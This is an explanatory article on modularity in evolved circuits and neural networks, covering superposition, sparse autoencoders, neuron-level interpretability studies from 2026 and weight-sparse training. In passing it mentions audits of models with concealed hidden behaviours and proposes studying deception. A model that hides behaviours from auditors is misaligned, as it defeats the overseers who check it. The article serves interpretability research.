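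### Why evolution may produce modules

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed one way that modules can evolve in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They simulated the evolution of small electronic circuits, keeping the best performers in each generation and making altered copies of them. In one task, a circuit with four inputs had to compute whether the first two differed from each other and the last two did as well. When this goal stayed fixed, the circuits that evolved worked but were not modular.

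Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between "both pairs differ" and "at least one pair differs". Both goals depend on whether each pair differs, but they combine the two results differently. The circuits evolved a module for each pair and a separate part to combine the results, so they could adapt to a switch by changing only that part. The modules tended to disappear once the goal stopped changing.

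Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson proposed a simpler cause in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013). Nerve fibres use space and energy, so an animal benefits from having fewer and shorter ones. They evolved small neural networks to detect whether an eight-pixel image had certain patterns on both the left and the right. When selection rewarded performance alone, Q was typically around 0.2. When selection also favoured fewer and shorter connections, Q rose to around 0.4, although the goal never changed. Many of these networks had separate modules for the left and right sides.

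These simulations used tiny networks, so they show that changing goals and connection costs can produce modules, but not that these pressures produced the modules in animals. Organisms also have many exceptions to modularity. Mutations in one human gene, FBN1, can cause Marfan syndrome, which affects the skeleton, the eyes and the aorta. The gene has one basic function, making a connective tissue protein, but many organs use that protein.

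Brains also mix functions. Neuroscientists have searched extensively for separate areas for grammar and meaning in the human language network, but they have not found a reliable separation at the level of voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*).

### Why training may not

Ordinary training has no connection cost like the one Clune and colleagues studied. The computer multiplies by every weight, including the useless ones, so having fewer connections doesn't reduce the computation. Many engineers add a penalty on the squares of the weights, but this can favour spreading a computation out. If two neurons carry the same signal, reading it from one of them with a weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while reading it from both with weights of 0.5 adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

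Language models also have no barriers like those between organs, because every layer writes to the same residual stream and every later layer can read it. However, predicting varied text involves many tasks that share subproblems, somewhat like the changing goals in Kashtan and Alon's experiment, though training mixes the tasks rather than switching between them.

Measurements suggest that training produces some modular structure. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues measured how well they could divide networks into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. But a group of strongly connected neurons may not have a function that people would recognise, and the networks studied were far smaller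 than current language models.

### Neurons with several meanings and superposition

Neurons may also not be sensible units of analysis. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and many have explained them by superposition, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas.

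Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network represents two features, *x* and *y*, with two neurons whose values are *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to both features. But there are only as many features as neurons, so there is no superposition, and adding the two values and halving the result recovers *x* exactly.

With superposition, exact recovery of features is generally impossible. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored all five as directions spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is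 fully present, each neighbour appears present at a strength of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees). Such false signals do little harm if features seldom occur together, and the network's nonlinear functions can remove the weaker ones.

Interference is much smaller when there are more numbers. Llama 3.1 405B's residual stream has 16,384 numbers, so two random directions in it typically overlap by about 1/√16,384, or 1/128. If 100 other features are fully active, their random interference with one feature typically adds up to about 10/128, or 8 percent. The stream could therefore hold many more than 16,384 features, as long as few are active at once.

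Superposition may be common in the residual stream and rare in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues argued that GPT-3 could probably recognise more people than it had neurons, which this view has to explain. GPT-3 may have used combinations of neurons. For example, neurons for basketball, Chicago and the name Michael could together identify Michael Jordan, and each could also help identify many other people.

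### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers need a way to find better ones, and sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt. From a list of activations **x**, a sparse autoencoder calculates a longer list of feature values **f**, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activations as

**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**,

where each **d** is the direction that represents one feature and **b** is a constant. Training adjusts the calculation and the directions to make the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible with few features active. If the model really stores sparse features in superposition, the hope is that these directions will match them.

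Researchers have used the resulting features to change models' behaviour and to compare models. But Arora and colleagues list several drawbacks. The rebuilt activations are never exact, and the remaining error is unexplained. Some features split into narrower ones. Others are subject to absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond in some cases because a more specific feature responds instead. For instance, a feature for words beginning with A might not respond to "apple". Methods that learn from labelled examples often do better at practical tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

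Despite these problems, sparse autoencoders helped in some of the audits of models with hidden behaviours. But even a correct list of a model's features would not show which of them work together as a module.

### The return to neurons

Several studies from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons as units of analysis too soon. Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, for example whether "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like" or "likes". Around 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the choice. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly.

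Part of the improvement came from examining the neurons' separate values just before the layer mixes them together. Earlier work had often examined the layer's output after mixing. The change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors lining features up with neurons during training.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that roughly 90 percent of the poles had one main job and another 7 percent had two related jobs. In 2023, an automated project that he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

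Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to do unrelated things have grown by small, sensible steps. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata warns that the 90 percent figure is only a rough guide, because it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

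In November, Cammarata's colleagues published more detailed tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, but some were truly polysemantic.

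Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons. From a description, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

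Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Facts were usually spread over many neurons, most of which represented related concepts.

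Neurons have also been useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

There is still more to explain in a larger model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

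This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' figure of 100 neurons. Their measure compares two forms of one verb, so it leaves out everything the model needs to predict a verb at all, whereas inneratom-ai's measure covers the whole prediction.

### Clear neurons do not imply modules

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, the network might not be modular. Each neuron could still affect thousands of others all over the network, so that no group could be understood by itself. Like the gene behind Marfan syndrome, the "John" neuron has one function, but removing it will affect answers about both software and the Bible. The 2026 studies of neurons therefore help with finding units, but they don't settle whether the units form modules.

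A network can also be modular when its neurons are not specialised. Saha and colleagues trained small networks on 11 tasks and focused on two that need different computations: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. They looked for a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only the first task and removing another part harms only the second. Neuroscientists treat this as the best evidence that two functions are separate.

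In networks that used tanh, a common nonlinear function, removing the most specialised neurons produced no double dissociation, with a score of 0.00. Removing combinations of neurons, as in the example with *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, raised the score to 0.37 when the combinations had to be at right angles to one another, and to 0.47 when other angles were allowed. The two tasks used largely separate computations spread over the same neurons.

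Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in language models, but the evidence is weaker. They judged the separation largely by whether sentences with similar grammar were close together in one subspace and sentences with similar meanings were close together in the other. This shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but the model may still use them together. The method also requires researchers to choose the two functions in advance, and nobody has a complete list of a language model's functions.

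Finding modules of this kind requires recording all the neurons together, which is easy in a network and hard in a brain. If brains have similar hidden modules, neuroscientists could have more trouble finding them. Saha and colleagues found that their grammar and meaning subspaces differed in how well they predicted activity in the human language areas, but this doesn't show that the brain has the same division.

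AI researchers have debated online whether brains or networks are easier to interpret. One participant who had studied the brain for years argued that brains are easier at the level of whole systems. Genes fix most of the long-range wiring before birth, so the visual cortex is at the back of everyone's head. Neurons can later change their connections only over short distances. In an artificial network, a function can be anywhere, and its location may change if engineers retrain the network.

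Another participant objected that fixed wiring does not prove that a brain's functions are fixed, because artificial networks also have fixed connections and can learn very different functions by changing only the connection strengths. Someone else suggested that more intelligent animals have more undifferentiated brain tissue, which would mean that intelligence limits modularity. The first participant replied that people greatly exaggerate how easily the cortex can reorganise itself.

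The brain's fixed layout is an advantage mainly for combining findings from different individuals. Researchers who study copies of one network don't need a fixed layout, though it would help them when a new model replaces the old one. Knowing where the visual cortex is also hasn't been enough for neuroscientists to explain how it works.

### Training networks to be easier to understand

Engineers can retrain a network with a penalty for untidy wiring, but nobody can repeat an animal's evolution with one. In an early attempt, Anthropic changed the neurons' nonlinear function to discourage superposition. According to *Anthropic's SoLU softmax linear unit*, this made the model perform worse. An extra normalisation step restored performance, but the researchers came to suspect that it also allowed superposition to return through small activations.

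Gao and colleagues constrained the weights directly. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. For a given number of nonzero weights, a wider network was both more capable and easier to interpret, because each neuron had fewer connections.

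One of the resulting explanations predicted a failure. To decide how many brackets should close a list in Python, a model averaged an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checked whether the average was high enough. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and found that long nested lists did make the model output one closing bracket instead of two. Such lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability, so studying an unusually simple network revealed something about networks that had not been simplified.

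Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was also difficult. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that both problems remained a year later.

Another option, which may take less compute, is to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and an ordinary model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quote. They suggest using this method to study a narrow topic such as deception. The results are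 preliminary, and the ordinary model was tiny, with four layers.

Sparse weights also don't guarantee modules. The four main components of the circuit for closing quotes have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The circuit isn't isolated, but it is easy to follow because these components have so few connections.

Sparsity also doesn't make every connection easy to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short description of when each weight matters, such as near words like "called" and "shouted". A description passed if keeping the weight only where the description applied undid at least 75 percent of the harm from removing the weight completely, and keeping it only everywhere else undid no more than 25 percent. By their strictest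 measure, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6 percent in another sparse model passed on new text, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. Sparsity clearly helped, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

Other researchers try to produce modules directly. Filan and colleagues found ways to make simple networks divide more cleanly into modules with little loss of accuracy. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes groups of neurons compete during training. Specialised groups emerged under both dense and sparse training, but only sparse training produced groups that could work without the others, so that a researcher could study each one separately.
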